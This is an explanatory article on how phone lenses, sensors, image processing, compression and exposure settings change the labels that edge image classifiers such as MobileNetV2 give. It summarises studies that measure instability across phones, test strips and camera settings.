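# How cameras, image processing and compression change what a vision model sees and answers on edge devices

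## What happens to an image between the lens and the model?

Edge inference means running a trained model on the device that captures the data, such as a phone or security camera, instead of on a server. The picture doesn't have to be sent over a network, so the answer comes faster, the feature works offline and the picture stays private. The model consists of fixed numbers, called weights, and a procedure for turning pixel values into an answer. Two phones with identical copies of a model can still label the same object differently, because differences in their lenses, sensors, processing software and file formats give the model different pixel values.

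Even two photos of the same object from the same phone can get different labels. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, photographed a water bottle twice with a Samsung Galaxy S10, a second or two apart, without touching the phone in between. They ran both pictures through MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones. It labeled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". The two photos look identical, and few of their pixels differ by more than 5%.

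### From the bottle to a raw image

The lens focuses light from the bottle onto the sensor. The phone maker chooses both parts, within the limits of a thin case. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, put a typical phone sensor at about 5 by 4 mm, against 36 by 24 mm in many professional-style cameras, and estimate that the phone's small lens opening collects roughly a hundredth of the light. Less light means more noise, the random variation in recorded brightness. The edges of the sensor also receive less light than the middle, so the corners of the picture start out darker.

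The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, components that convert light into electric charge. A photodiode cannot tell colours apart, so sensor makers cover each one with a red, green or blue filter, usually in a repeating mosaic called the Bayer pattern. The filters' exact response varies between sensor models. Auto exposure sets the camera's sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and, where adjustable, aperture. These settings determine how much light the sensor gathers and how strongly the phone amplifies the signal. An app can request its own values, but the platform's values replace them whenever auto exposure is on, according to *HAL subsystem*, Android's documentation for the layer between the operating system and the camera hardware.

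The result is a raw image, which consists of sensor readings before most processing, usually with one colour value per pixel. A typical phone sensor in 2021 recorded that value in 10 bits, which allows 1,024 levels. Where the bottle's cap falls on a red-filtered pixel, the raw image holds only a red reading. In Android's pipeline model, raw output is assumed to be unprocessed, but Cidon and colleagues warn that phone makers typically give developers no access to the data ahead of the processing chip, so a "raw" file may already have passed through some stages.

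### The image signal processor

The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software that turn sensor readings into a viewable colour image. It first subtracts the small value that the sensor reports even in darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners. Demosaicing then estimates the two missing colour values at each pixel from the pixels around it, so two thirds of the colour values in the bottle photograph are estimates. White balance scales the colour channels so that neutral objects look neutral under the scene's light; without it, a white cap would look orange under a warm lamp. Tone mapping compresses the wide brightness range of the raw image into the narrower range of an ordinary one, generally 8 to 10 bits per channel. Noise reduction smooths away speckle but can also erase fine print on the bottle.

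Chip makers build the ISP and phone makers tune it. Delbracio and colleagues explain that two manufacturers can buy the same ISP and produce different-looking photographs with it. A manufacturer may also sell one camera with different colour settings in different regions, slightly more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. The order of the steps varies too. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) notes that a modern ISP can have hundreds of proprietary stages, so any short list of them is a simplification.

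App developers have only coarse control over this processing. On Android they can turn some processing blocks off, but not demosaicing, colour correction or the tone curve. Many blocks also have a fast mode, meant for previews and video, and a high-quality mode, meant for still photographs. On some phones these modes do the same thing. Where they differ, the bottle in the live viewfinder has been processed differently from the bottle in the saved photograph.

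Most phones make one photograph by capturing a burst of frames and merging them to reduce noise. HDR+, the method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight frames. Neural networks are also replacing more of the processing stages. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes designs in which one network, trained for a specific camera, replaces the whole sequence of stages, and *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (2026) uses such a network for demosaicing, noise reduction, frame merging and sharpening together. According to *LAION-Mobile* (2026), neural processing in phones from 2018 to 2020 was mostly multi-frame noise reduction, whereas current flagship phones generate texture. Some of the fine detail on the bottle may therefore be plausible texture that the network generated, and it can differ between phones.

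### From the file to the input tensor

The camera app then compresses the image with a codec, a method for encoding and decoding images. In experiments by Cidon and colleagues, the Samsung phone saved JPEG files and the iPhone saved HEIF files, which use HEVC coding. Both formats normally discard some detail to save space. The phone maker sets the defaults in its own camera app, but developers can choose the format and quality if their apps write their own files. Before a classifier processes the photo, a decoder rebuilds the grid of red, green and blue values from the file. The operating system usually supplies the decoder, though a developer can bundle another. After lossy compression, the rebuilt values are close but not identical to the ISP's output.

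Many apps never create an image file. Android's CameraX library, for example, can pass live frames straight to a model. Its default format stores brightness for every pixel but colour at a lower resolution, and the hardware may deliver a different frame size from the one the developer requests. These frames skip JPEG compression, but the lens, sensor and ISP still affect them. Industrial cameras also rely on the supplier of the circuit board and its drivers. Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, argues that this software is part of the inference path because buffering and compression help shape what reaches the model. The argument is based on vendor documentation and earlier studies, not new measurements.

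A full-size photograph is far too large for MobileNetV2. The recipe in the *mobilenet_v2* documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, resizes the image to 256 pixels, cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. It then subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel and divides by a fixed spread. The result, called the input tensor, is an array of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

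The app developer controls this step and can easily get it wrong without noticing, because a mistake doesn't crash the app. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for MobileNetV2, and the newer set requires resizing to 232 pixels instead of 256. A developer who uses the wrong size for the chosen weights makes the bottle about 10% too large or too small in the input.

### How scores become a label

The model computes 1,000 scores from the tensor, one for each category in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train it. The label for an input x is the category k with the highest score f_k(x). Apps often display a confidence percentage instead of the score. The softmax function produces this percentage by converting the scores into positive shares that add up to one, without changing their ranking.

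The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Suppose the bottle photograph scores 8.20 for "water bottle" and 8.15 for "bubble". The margin is 0.05, and softmax makes "water bottle" about 5% more probable than "bubble". If the "water bottle" score falls by 0.03 and the "bubble" score rises by 0.03, the label changes to "bubble". The decision boundary between the two categories is the set of inputs for which their scores tie for highest.

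Small margins seem to account for most of the changed labels. Cidon and colleagues examined photographs that the model labelled correctly from one phone and wrongly from another, and found that its confidence was mostly low, and about equally low for the right and wrong answers. Small margins can't explain a noticeable group of exceptions, where the model's confidence was very high on one phone and low on the other.

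### How invisible changes add up

The arithmetic is easy to follow for a linear score, w·x + b, which multiplies each of the 150,528 input values by its own weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant b. If the scores for "water bottle" and "bubble" are both linear, the margin between them is also linear, and its w is the difference between their weights. If the device changes the input from x to x + η, where η lists the change in every value, the margin changes by w·η, the sum of each change times its weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to show how many tiny changes can produce one large change in a score.

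Whether they do depends on the signs. Keep the margin of 0.05 and assume the following:

- Input values run from 0 to 1, before the subtraction and division in the last step of the recipe.
- Every weight in w has size 0.001; 55% of the weights are positive and 45% negative.
- Every input value changes by 1/255, or about 0.0039, a single step on the 8-bit scale and too little for anyone to notice.

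| Change to the input | Calculation | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Each value goes up or down at random | 0.001 × 0.0039 × √150,528 | about 0.0015, in either direction |
| Every value goes down | 0.001 × 0.0039 × 150,528 × (0.55 − 0.45) | down by about 0.059 |
| Each value goes whichever way lowers the margin | 0.001 × 0.0039 × 150,528 | down by about 0.59 |

Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of values. The noise in this example would have to be about 33 times stronger, enough to show as grain, before its typical effect matched the margin. Uniformly darkening the image by one step, which is too small to see, is enough to change the model's answer from "bottle" to "bubble". The effect of this darkening grows in proportion to the number of values, unless the positive and negative weights balance; with an exact 50–50 split,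 it would have no effect. A colour shift works the same way within one channel. Resizing makes noise even weaker relative to a uniform shift, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces independent noise but leaves the shift unchanged.

Near a given image, deep networks can behave much as if they were linear. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that to change a classifier's label, random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest perturbation that would change it, where d is the number of input values. The factor is about 400 for ImageNet-sized inputs. The proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. In tests of a more general version of the formula on two large networks of the time, VGG-F and VGG-19, the measured averages came within about 4% of the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers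 to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √d scaling for those two kinds of noise if the linear classifier's weights are random.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that tiny perturbations succeed when the decision boundary lies close to the data, however many dimensions the image has. That caution seems right here, because extra pixels add terms to w·x as well as to w·η, so the margin can grow along with the disturbance. A photograph is fragile when its margin is small compared with w·η, and having 150,528 inputs doesn't guarantee that.

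Cidon and colleagues attribute the changed label between the two Galaxy photographs to random noise during capture, but in the linear example such noise would almost never be enough. Perhaps the margin was very small. The difference between the pictures may also not have been independent noise by the time it reached the model, because demosaicing, noise reduction and compression all spread a disturbance over neighbouring pixels. Auto exposure or white balance may also have differed slightly between the shots. Comparing the two photographs does not separate these causes.

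### Attacks and changed scenes

The bottom row of the table describes an adversarial input, one that somebody has deliberately altered to cause a wrong answer. The attacker uses the model's own weights to work out which way to change each value. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by adding a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A phone's changes come from its optics and software, not from such a search, and they can raise the margin as easily as lower it. Still, partly random perturbations can be dangerous. When Fawzi and colleagues confined an attacker to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions of the input space, the smallest successful change was only about ten times larger than that of an unrestricted attacker.

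Turning the bottle, stepping closer or switching on a lamp changes the light before it reaches the lens. Because the scene has changed, a different answer may be right. To measure the device's effect alone, researchers have to keep the scene constant, which is why Cidon and colleagues mounted their phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. Outside a laboratory, the scene and the device's processing often change together. When someone switches on a lamp, for example, auto exposure and white balance also adjust, and they do so differently on each phone.

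## How often do different phones give different answers, and why does accuracy hide it?

In an experiment presented at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2021, Cidon and colleagues ran the same MobileNetV2 model on photographs from five phones. The model was right about equally often on all five, but for roughly one image in six or seven it was right with some phones and wrong with others. Accuracy hides these differences because it is only the share of images that a model labels correctly, which can be the same for two phones even when the model gets different images right.

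### What instability counts

Cidon and colleagues proposed a different measure, instability, which is the share of scenes that the model labels correctly in at least one version and wrongly in at least one other. A version can be a photograph from a particular phone, or one photograph saved in a particular file format. Let X be the set of scenes, P the set of versions, y the true label of a scene and ŷ_i the model's label for version i. Then:

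instability = (number of scenes in X where ŷ_i = y for some i in P and ŷ_j ≠ y for some j in P) ÷ (number of scenes in X)

A scene that the model labels wrongly in every version counts as stable, even if the wrong labels differ, on the grounds that it is hard to say which wrong label is worse. An example is a water bottle labeled "bubble" on one phone and "pillow" on another. Such scenes stay in the denominator, so a model that is always wrong has an instability of zero, and an instability figure therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

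Suppose two phones photograph the same 100 scenes, and the model is right on 60 of them from each phone, so accuracy is 60% on both. If these are the same 60 scenes, instability is 0%. If the two sets of 60 overlap as little as possible, they share 20 scenes, because there are only 100 in total. The model then gets 40 scenes right only from phone A and another 40 only from phone B, so instability is 80%. In general, if the model is right from both phones on k scenes, then 120 − 2k scenes are unstable, and k can be anything from 20 to 60.

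If the model gets b scenes right only from phone A and c scenes right only from phone B, then instability is b + c, as a share of all scenes. The accuracy drop from A to B is only b − c, as a share of the same total, because the scenes gained by switching phones offset the scenes lost.

A simpler measure is the rate of changed labels, which counts every scene whose label differs between the two phones. It requires no true labels, so a developer can compute it from any pile of paired photographs. It also counts changes that may not matter, such as one wrong label replacing another. The three measures treat a single photographed water bottle as follows:

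| Label from phone A | Label from phone B | Accuracy drop from A to B | Unstable? | Changed label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water bottle | water bottle | no effect | no | no |
| water bottle | bubble | one scene larger | yes | yes |
| bubble | water bottle | one scene smaller | yes | yes |
| bubble | bubble | no effect | no | no |
| bubble | pillow | no effect | no | yes |

In one skin-cancer study, instability was three times the drop in accuracy. The study was published in German as *Domänenübergreifende diagnostische Genauigkeit eines DL‐CNN* and in English as *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*. A commercial classifier judged 350 skin lesions twice, once from an image taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin) and once from an ordinary close-up. It was right on 279 of the dermatoscope images and 241 of the close-ups,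 a drop of 38 lesions, or about 11 percentage points. But it got 76 lesions right only in the dermatoscope image and 38 right only in the close-up, so instability was 114 out of 350, or 33%. These two kinds of image differ far more than pictures from two phones do, so the 33% should not be used as an estimate for phones.

### More phones, more instability

For a fixed set of scenes, adding a third phone cannot lower instability, and in practice it usually raises it. A scene with one right label and one wrong label stays unstable whatever label the third photograph gets, but a scene that was stable with two phones can become unstable with three.

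Suppose a model is tested on 100 scenes. It is always right on 52 and always wrong on 32. On the other 16, it is equally likely to be right or wrong on each phone, independently of the others. Its expected accuracy is 60% on every phone. Expected instability is 8% with two phones, 12% with three, 14% with four and 15% with five, and it never exceeds 16%. The increase comes only from adding phones, so two-phone and five-phone figures are not directly comparable.

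A five-phone instability figure can still be roughly converted into an average for pairs of phones. Five phones form ten pairs. If the model is right on four phones and wrong on one, or the reverse, four of the ten pairs have one right and one wrong answer. If the split is three to two, six pairs do. Average instability across all pairs is therefore between 40% and 60% of the five-phone figure.

### Five phones in front of a screen

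Cidon and colleagues collected 1,537 images of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks from Flickr, Amazon's shopping pages and their own photography. They mounted five phones in front of a screen: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10, an HTC Desire 10 Lifestyle and a Motorola Moto G5. An app on each phone sent a request to a server to display an image, waited for it to appear and then took the picture. The team repeated this from five positions, from left to right at a fixed height.

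The paper reports 68,125 photographs in total. Photographing 1,537 images with five phones at five positions would produce 38,425, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

MobileNetV2 then labelled the photographs, using fixed weights from ordinary ImageNet training, so it had not adapted to any of the five phones. The researchers checked the labels by hand. Some ImageNet categories overlap, so they accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine. When a picture held several objects, they considered only the one clearly in the foreground.

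Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but 14% to 17% of the images were unstable. For example, the model labeled one displayed backpack "backpack" in the Samsung's photo and "pillow" in the iPhone's. Instability was about 15% for most of the five categories and noticeably higher for some. This difference was not visible in the accuracy for each category. Instability also varied slightly with camera position.

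The accuracies alone are compatible with almost any level of instability. A phone with 64% accuracy and one with 59% must differ in correctness on at least 5% of the images. But the model could also have classified every image correctly on about three phones and incorrectly on the other two, which would make the instability 100%. The measured instability is close to the bottom of that range, so the model mostly succeeded and failed on the same images whichever phone took the picture.

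By the conversion above, instability for an average pair of these phones was between 6% and 10%, which is the relevant figure for someone who replaces one phone with another. The 14% to 17% figure is more relevant to a developer whose app has to work on all five.

### Repeat photographs and confidence scores

Some of this instability would have appeared without changing phones, as it did with the two Galaxy photographs of the water bottle. The effect of changing phones therefore has to be judged against the instability between repeat photographs from one phone.

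Cidon and colleagues compared the five photographs that each phone took of each displayed image. Instability was below about 10% on all four Android phones in their chart, which the paper describes as much lower than the instability across phones. The published paper calls the five images repeat photographs of the same object, but the earlier preprint lists five camera positions, so the comparison mixes random noise with changes of viewing angle. Instability would presumably be even lower if the phone stayed still. The experiment does show that switching phones changed correctness more often than moving one phone sideways did.

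The same image can be unstable for both reasons, so subtracting the floor from the 14% to 17% would not isolate the effect of the phones. A cleaner test would be to take two photographs with each phone from each position. Researchers could then compare two pictures from one phone with two from different phones, and both figures would be based on the same number of versions.

On stable images, high confidence was a good sign that the label was correct. On unstable images, confidence was mostly low whether the label was right or wrong. An app could therefore use low confidence as a warning that another phone might have given a different answer, but not to decide which phone's answer to trust.

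In the exceptions, the model was very confident on only one of the phones. A confidence threshold, which is a common safeguard, stops the phones from showing conflicting labels for these images, but they still behave differently. If an app shows a label only when confidence is above 80%, the owner of the first phone gets an answer and the owner of the second gets none. The paper calls this group of images noticeable but doesn't report its size or how often the confident answer was right.

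### Training on one phone and testing on another

Many developers train a model on photographs from whatever phone they have. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) measured how such a model performs on photographs from another phone. They studied federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model while the photographs stay on the phones. Differences between cameras then affect the training data as well as the pictures that the finished model receives.

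The researchers used nine phones, three each from Samsung, LG and Google. Each maker's high-end, mid-range and low-end models were released at least two years apart. Each phone stood on a tripod in a dark room and photographed images on a monitor, drawn from 12 ImageNet categories that are easy to tell apart, including ambulance, accordion, orangutan and French loaf. The researchers kept both raw images and the pictures from each phone's default camera app. The drops were larger on the raw images.

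The cross-device test used MobileNetV3-small, a small network trained on one phone's pictures and tested on pictures from all nine. Accuracy was always highest on the phone that supplied the training pictures. Across the 72 combinations of different training and test phones, it fell by 19.4% on average, with a range of 1.0% to 50.7%.

| Phone | Mean drop when trained on this phone and tested on the others | Mean drop when trained on another phone and tested on this one |
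|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 5 | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| Google Pixel 2 | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| Google Nexus 5X | 24.5% | 16.7% |
| LG Velvet | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| LG G7 | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| LG G4 | 16.2% | 21.7% |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | 24.5% | 33.6% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 | 22.8% | 20.3% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on which of the two phones the model was trained on. A model trained on the Galaxy S9 lost 50.7% on the Galaxy S22, the worst result of all, while a model trained on the S22 lost 21.9% on the S9. The drop therefore reflects what the model learned from its training pictures as well as how much the two cameras differ. Sharing a brand helped the two Pixels but not the two Samsung phones. The smallest drop was from the Pixel 2 to the Pixel 5, which Kim and colleagues put down to similar hardware and software.

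Training on all nine phones reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers roughly matched each phone's share of the training data to its market share, which gave the Galaxy S6 38% and the Galaxy S9 27%. Accuracy on the other seven phones was 3.2% to 16.9% lower than on these two. Their smaller shares of the training data do not fully explain the gap, because the lowest accuracy was on the Galaxy S22, which had the third-largest share. And when the researchers left the S6, the Nexus 5X or the G4 out of training, accuracy on the omitted phone generally went up.

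### Percent or percentage points?

Kim and colleagues don't say whether these drops are relative or in percentage points. The drops seem to be relative, judging by other figures in the paper. For example, they describe a rise in accuracy from 61.17% to 64.71% as a 5.8% improvement. The difference is 3.5 percentage points, which is 5.8% of 61.17.

The two readings give quite different results. The paper's baseline model, trained on the mixture of phones, averages 64% accuracy across devices. From there, a relative drop of 19.4% leaves about 52%, and a drop of 19.4 percentage points leaves about 45%. For the worst pair, the relative reading gives 32% and the percentage-point reading gives 13%, not far above the 8% expected from random guessing among 12 categories. The relative reading seems more likely, but the cross-device results don't include each model's accuracy on its own phone, which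 would confirm which reading is right.

On either reading, the 19.4% isn't directly comparable to the 14% to 17% from the five-phone experiment. The 19.4% is the net loss of accuracy between two phones, after gains have cancelled some of the losses, while the 14% to 17% adds gains and losses together over five phones. The models also differ, because Cidon and colleagues used one fixed model with general training, while each row of the nine-phone table is for a model trained on a single phone.

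An accuracy drop sets a lower limit on instability, because b + c cannot be smaller than b − c. If the drops are relative and a model starts from 64%, the average drop of 19.4% means correctness changed on at least 12% of the scenes for an average pair of phones. The corresponding range in the five-phone experiment was 6% to 10%. I would expect a gap in this direction if training on one phone's pictures makes a model depend on that phone's colours and contrast, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the cause.

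### How far the laboratory figures carry

Both experiments photographed a screen, which is a good way to give every phone the same scene. But that scene is flat and motionless, and all its colours are mixtures of the screen's red, green and blue. The phones never have to handle a moving subject or a bright window behind it, where their processing might differ most. The screen's grid of pixels can also interact with the sensor's grid and produce ripples in the photo that a real bottle would not. It is hard to say whether using a screen makes instability larger or smaller overall.

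The choice of objects probably raised the five-phone figure. Three of the five categories were bottles, so the model probably often gave nearly equal scores to labels such as "beer bottle" and "wine bottle". Accuracy of about 60% also allows much more instability than higher accuracy would. If a model is right on 95% of the images from each of two phones, instability between them can't exceed 10%. The number of images is less of a concern, because with 1,537 of them the sampling error on a figure of 15% is about two percentage points either way. That error doesn't measure how well the five categories represent other things people photograph.

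The phones are old, released between 2016 and 2019 in the five-phone experiment and between 2015 and 2022 in the nine-phone dataset. Newer phones aren't necessarily more alike, given that the Galaxy S22, the newest of the nine, was the hardest to transfer a model to. Both teams also seem to have used a single handset of each model, so their results can't separate differences between phone designs from differences between individual handsets. MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3-small are small networks, and their error rates may not apply to larger ones.

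### Real test strips

Medical test strips suit a field comparison because several phones can photograph the same strip and an expert can establish the right answer. *Leveraging Deep Learning to Address Diagnostic Challenges with Insufficient Image Data* (2025) tested an app on 30 strips that were negative or had a low or high concentration of the target substance. The app read all 30 correctly with a Redmi Note 6 Pro and an Asus Zenfone 5Z. With a Sony Z5, it misread two low-concentration strips as high, an accuracy of 93.3%. The three phones therefore disagreed on 2 of the 30 strips, an instability of 6.7%. With so few strips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

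A much larger study found no clear effect of the phone. Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation*, trained a MobileNetV3 model on 22,576 photographs of 17 types of test strip, for diseases including malaria, Chagas disease and COVID-19. The photographs came from more than 20 phone models. For three types of COVID-19 test, the team had enough strips photographed by several phones to compare nine phones per type. They compared each phone's accuracy with the other phones' average on the same strips, then shuffled the phone names within each strip 3,000 times to see how large the differences would be by chance.

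The p-values were 0.71, 0.11 and 0.47, all above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Two phones, a Xiaomi Mi9T and a Motorola Moto E6 Play, each stood out on only one test type. With this many comparisons, a couple of such results would be expected by chance.

This is encouraging, but it tests accuracy, not instability. If phone A gives a wrong reading on ten strips and phone B on ten different ones, their accuracies are equal and the shuffling test finds no difference, even though the reading has changed on 20 strips. The conditions were also favourable. The app shows an outline to help the user line up the strip, and the software crops the picture to the area with the bands. The researchers randomly varied brightness and colour during training. They held back some types of test strip to test the model on new ones, but they didn't hold back any phones, so the model had probably trained on pictures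 from the phones being compared.

### Rooms, water, skin and leaves

Large drops do occur away from screens when the training images come from one phone. *Machine Learning Models for Indoor Positioning Using Bluetooth RSSI and Video Data* (2025) used camera images to work out where in a building a phone was. A MobileNetV1 model trained only on Google Pixel images had an accuracy of 0.92 on test images from the Pixel and 0.73 on those from a Xiaomi Redmi, a fall of 19 percentage points. The relative fall is 21%, which is close to the nine-phone average if that average is also relative. However, the two phones supplied separate sets of images, so part of the gap may come from differences in what they photographed.

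Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, controlled the scene much more tightly. They photographed water clouded with milk inside a 3D-printed box with fixed LED lighting. They trained a model on pictures from a Samsung Galaxy A52 to estimate cloudiness in NTU, the standard unit, then applied it without retraining to Huawei P60 Pro pictures of 103 samples. Below 10 NTU, the errors were about as small as on the Samsung. In cloudier water, the model's estimates were too low, and the gap grew as cloudiness rose.

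Unlike labels that flip in both directions, an error that always points the same way shows up as lower accuracy, and a correction for the particular phone may undo part of it. The cause is uncertain in this case. The Samsung used manual exposure and white balance, but the Huawei's files recorded automatic exposure. If cloudier water changed the brightness of the scene, the Huawei's automatic exposure could have partly removed the signal that the model was measuring.

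Changing the camera appears to affect fine distinctions more than coarse ones. *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades* (2026) graded facial features from photographs. For forehead pigmentation, the models chose the exact grade for 58.7% of pictures from a DSLR camera, 55.2% from a tablet and 50.5% from a phone. But for most facial features, more than 84% of the grades from both mobile devices were within one step of the right answer. We would expect this if margins are small, since many faces lie near the line between two neighbouring grades and few lie near a line two grades away.

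Results from plant studies are more mixed, partly because of the studies' designs. *Spotibot* (2025) measured disease spots on rose petals with a Samsung Galaxy A52 and a Xiaomi Poco X3 Pro and found highly similar results, with small differences in spot diameter. *LMRNet* (2026) describes a field test of a rice-disease app on three phones, with 30 photographs per category, so each photograph accounts for 3.3 percentage points of a category's accuracy. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model's confidence was above 85%, so a phone could lower the measured accuracy by making the model less confident, even if every label stayed the same.

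Some tests change the phone and other conditions at the same time. In *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection* (2026), the test photographs of chilli leaves come from different villages and different phones than the training photographs. This is a sensible check on whether an app will work for new farmers, but a fall in accuracy could come from the soil, the light or the camera.

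*Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (2024) separated the effect of a new device from that of a new country. The model worked well without retraining on images from a new country when they came from a device already in the training data. A new device hurt performance more than a new country did. Adding images from the new device to the training set improved the results until further images stopped helping.

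## How much do the sensor and exposure settings change the answer?

A camera's exposure settings can more than halve a model's accuracy. In a 2024 experiment that photographed the same pictures with one camera at different settings, a standard classifier labelled 80% of them correctly at the best manual settings but only 32% with automatic exposure. The effect of the sensor is harder to measure because phones with different sensors nearly always process images differently too.

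### Noise, pixels and lenses

Photons reach a pixel at random moments. If a pixel collects S electrons on average, the number varies by about √S from one photograph to the next, which is called shot noise. The electronics add read noise, typically a few electrons, when they measure the charge. Independent random errors add up as squares, so with read noise of r electrons the signal-to-noise ratio is:

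SNR = S / √(S + r²)

With r = 3 electrons, this gives:

| Electrons collected | Total noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | √1,009 ≈ 31.8 | about 31 |
| 100 | √109 ≈ 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | √19 ≈ 4.4 | 2.3 |

Removing all read noise would hardly change the first row but would raise the last to 3.2, so better electronics help mostly at night and in shadows.

A pixel twice as wide collects four times the light. In the darkest case above, S rises from 10 to 40 and the SNR from 2.3 to 5.7. Adding four small pixels together gives an SNR of only 4.6, because each adds its own read noise. In the brightest case, the large pixel and the four small ones both reach an SNR of about 63. For a classifier that shrinks the photograph, the total area of the sensor should matter more than the number of pixels. Shrinking the short side of a 12-megapixel photograph from 3,000 to 256 pixels can average about 137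 pixels into one. If their noise is independent, that raises an SNR of 2.3 to about 27.

Averaging repeated photographs doesn't remove fixed-pattern noise, because the same pixels read slightly too high or too low every time. The pattern differs even between two handsets of the same model, which is one reason to test more than one handset of each model. *MERIT* (2026), a paper on converting one camera's raw images to resemble another's, attributes a significant part of the difference between cameras to such camera-dependent noise patterns.

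The lens adds blur, usually more towards the corners, and shading, which darkens the corners. If a corner receives a quarter as much light as the centre, its SNR is at best about half as high. Brightening the corner afterwards amplifies its noise along with the signal. Shrinking the photograph hides most slight blur on a large object, but the blur remains when a model has to detect small or distant objects in the full-size image.

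Colour filters change the values even without any noise. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) gives the raw value in one colour channel as:

x = ∫ ρ(λ) R(λ) L(λ) dλ

Here ρ is the power of the light at wavelength λ, R is the share that the object reflects and L is the sensor's sensitivity. Two sensors with different L record different colours for the same bottle under the same lamp. The difference also depends on the lamp, so no single correction works under all lighting. To study this, Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues collected a dataset of 18 scenes, four cameras and 390 kinds of light (*Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images*, 2025).

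### ISO, shutter speed and aperture

Shutter speed, aperture and ISO all change the brightness of the picture, but only shutter speed and aperture change how much light the sensor collects. *TaCOS* (2024), a method for designing cameras in simulation, writes the measured intensity as I = E × G × φ, where E is exposure time, G is gain, which increases with ISO, and φ is the light coming from the scene.

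Suppose a pixel collects 1,000 electrons in a tenth of a second. With a shutter speed of a thousandth of a second and 100 times the gain, the picture is equally bright, but the pixel has collected only 10 electrons. If read noise stays at 3 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 31 to 2.3.

Each setting also has a side effect:

- A slower shutter speed blurs anything that moves, including the view from an unsteady hand.
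- A wider aperture keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.
- A higher ISO amplifies noise along with the signal, and bright areas reach the highest recordable value sooner.

Once a pixel reaches that highest value, more light doesn't change it. A white label and the slightly darker print on it can then get the same number, and no later processing can recover the difference. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so their auto exposure mainly trades shutter speed against ISO.

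### One camera, 27 settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of sensor and exposure settings with a real camera. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-category subset of ImageNet. They displayed each picture on a 55-inch television in a dark room and photographed it with a Canon EOS RP, whose sensor is much larger than any phone's.

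The test set uses 1,000 of the pictures. The team photographed each picture with the ceiling lamps on and again with them off, each time taking five shots with auto exposure and one at each of 27 manual settings. The manual settings combined three values each of ISO (250, 2,000 and 16,000), shutter speed (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and aperture (f/5, f/9 and f/16). Together, these settings span a factor of more than 160,000 in brightness, so many of the photographs were bound to be nearly black or nearly white.

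The researchers ran the photographs through fixed models, including ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and EfficientNet-B0, a small one suited to phones. DINOv2-g is about 40 times as large as ResNet-50 and was trained on 142 million images.

| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
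| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The researchers picked the best setting after seeing the test results, which slightly inflates its score. But ResNet-50's five best settings with the lamps on averaged 79.0%, so a score close to 80.1% doesn't depend on one setting. The five worst averaged 4.5%.

Accuracy on the original pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on the photographs. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 were less than two percentage points apart on the originals but 19 points apart under auto exposure. With a well-chosen camera setting, EfficientNet-B0 came within a point of DINOv2-g's accuracy under auto exposure, although DINOv2-g has about 200 times as many weights.

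*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same photographs, reports that ResNet-50 was right on 92.4% of the scenes when the ideal setting was chosen separately for each picture. The model was right at all 27 settings on at most about 5% of the scenes, because its accuracy at the worst settings was no higher than that. Instability across the settings was therefore at least roughly 87%. This isn't comparable to the 14% to 17% across five phones, because no phone would choose most of these exposures and comparing more versions of each scene raises instability anyway.

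### Was the bright screen to blame?

Auto exposure did worse than the average manual setting for ResNet-50. The same was true of nine of the twelve models in the 2025 analysis. Many of the manual settings were extreme, so auto exposure should have easily beaten their average. Something about the scene may have caused the camera to set a poor exposure.

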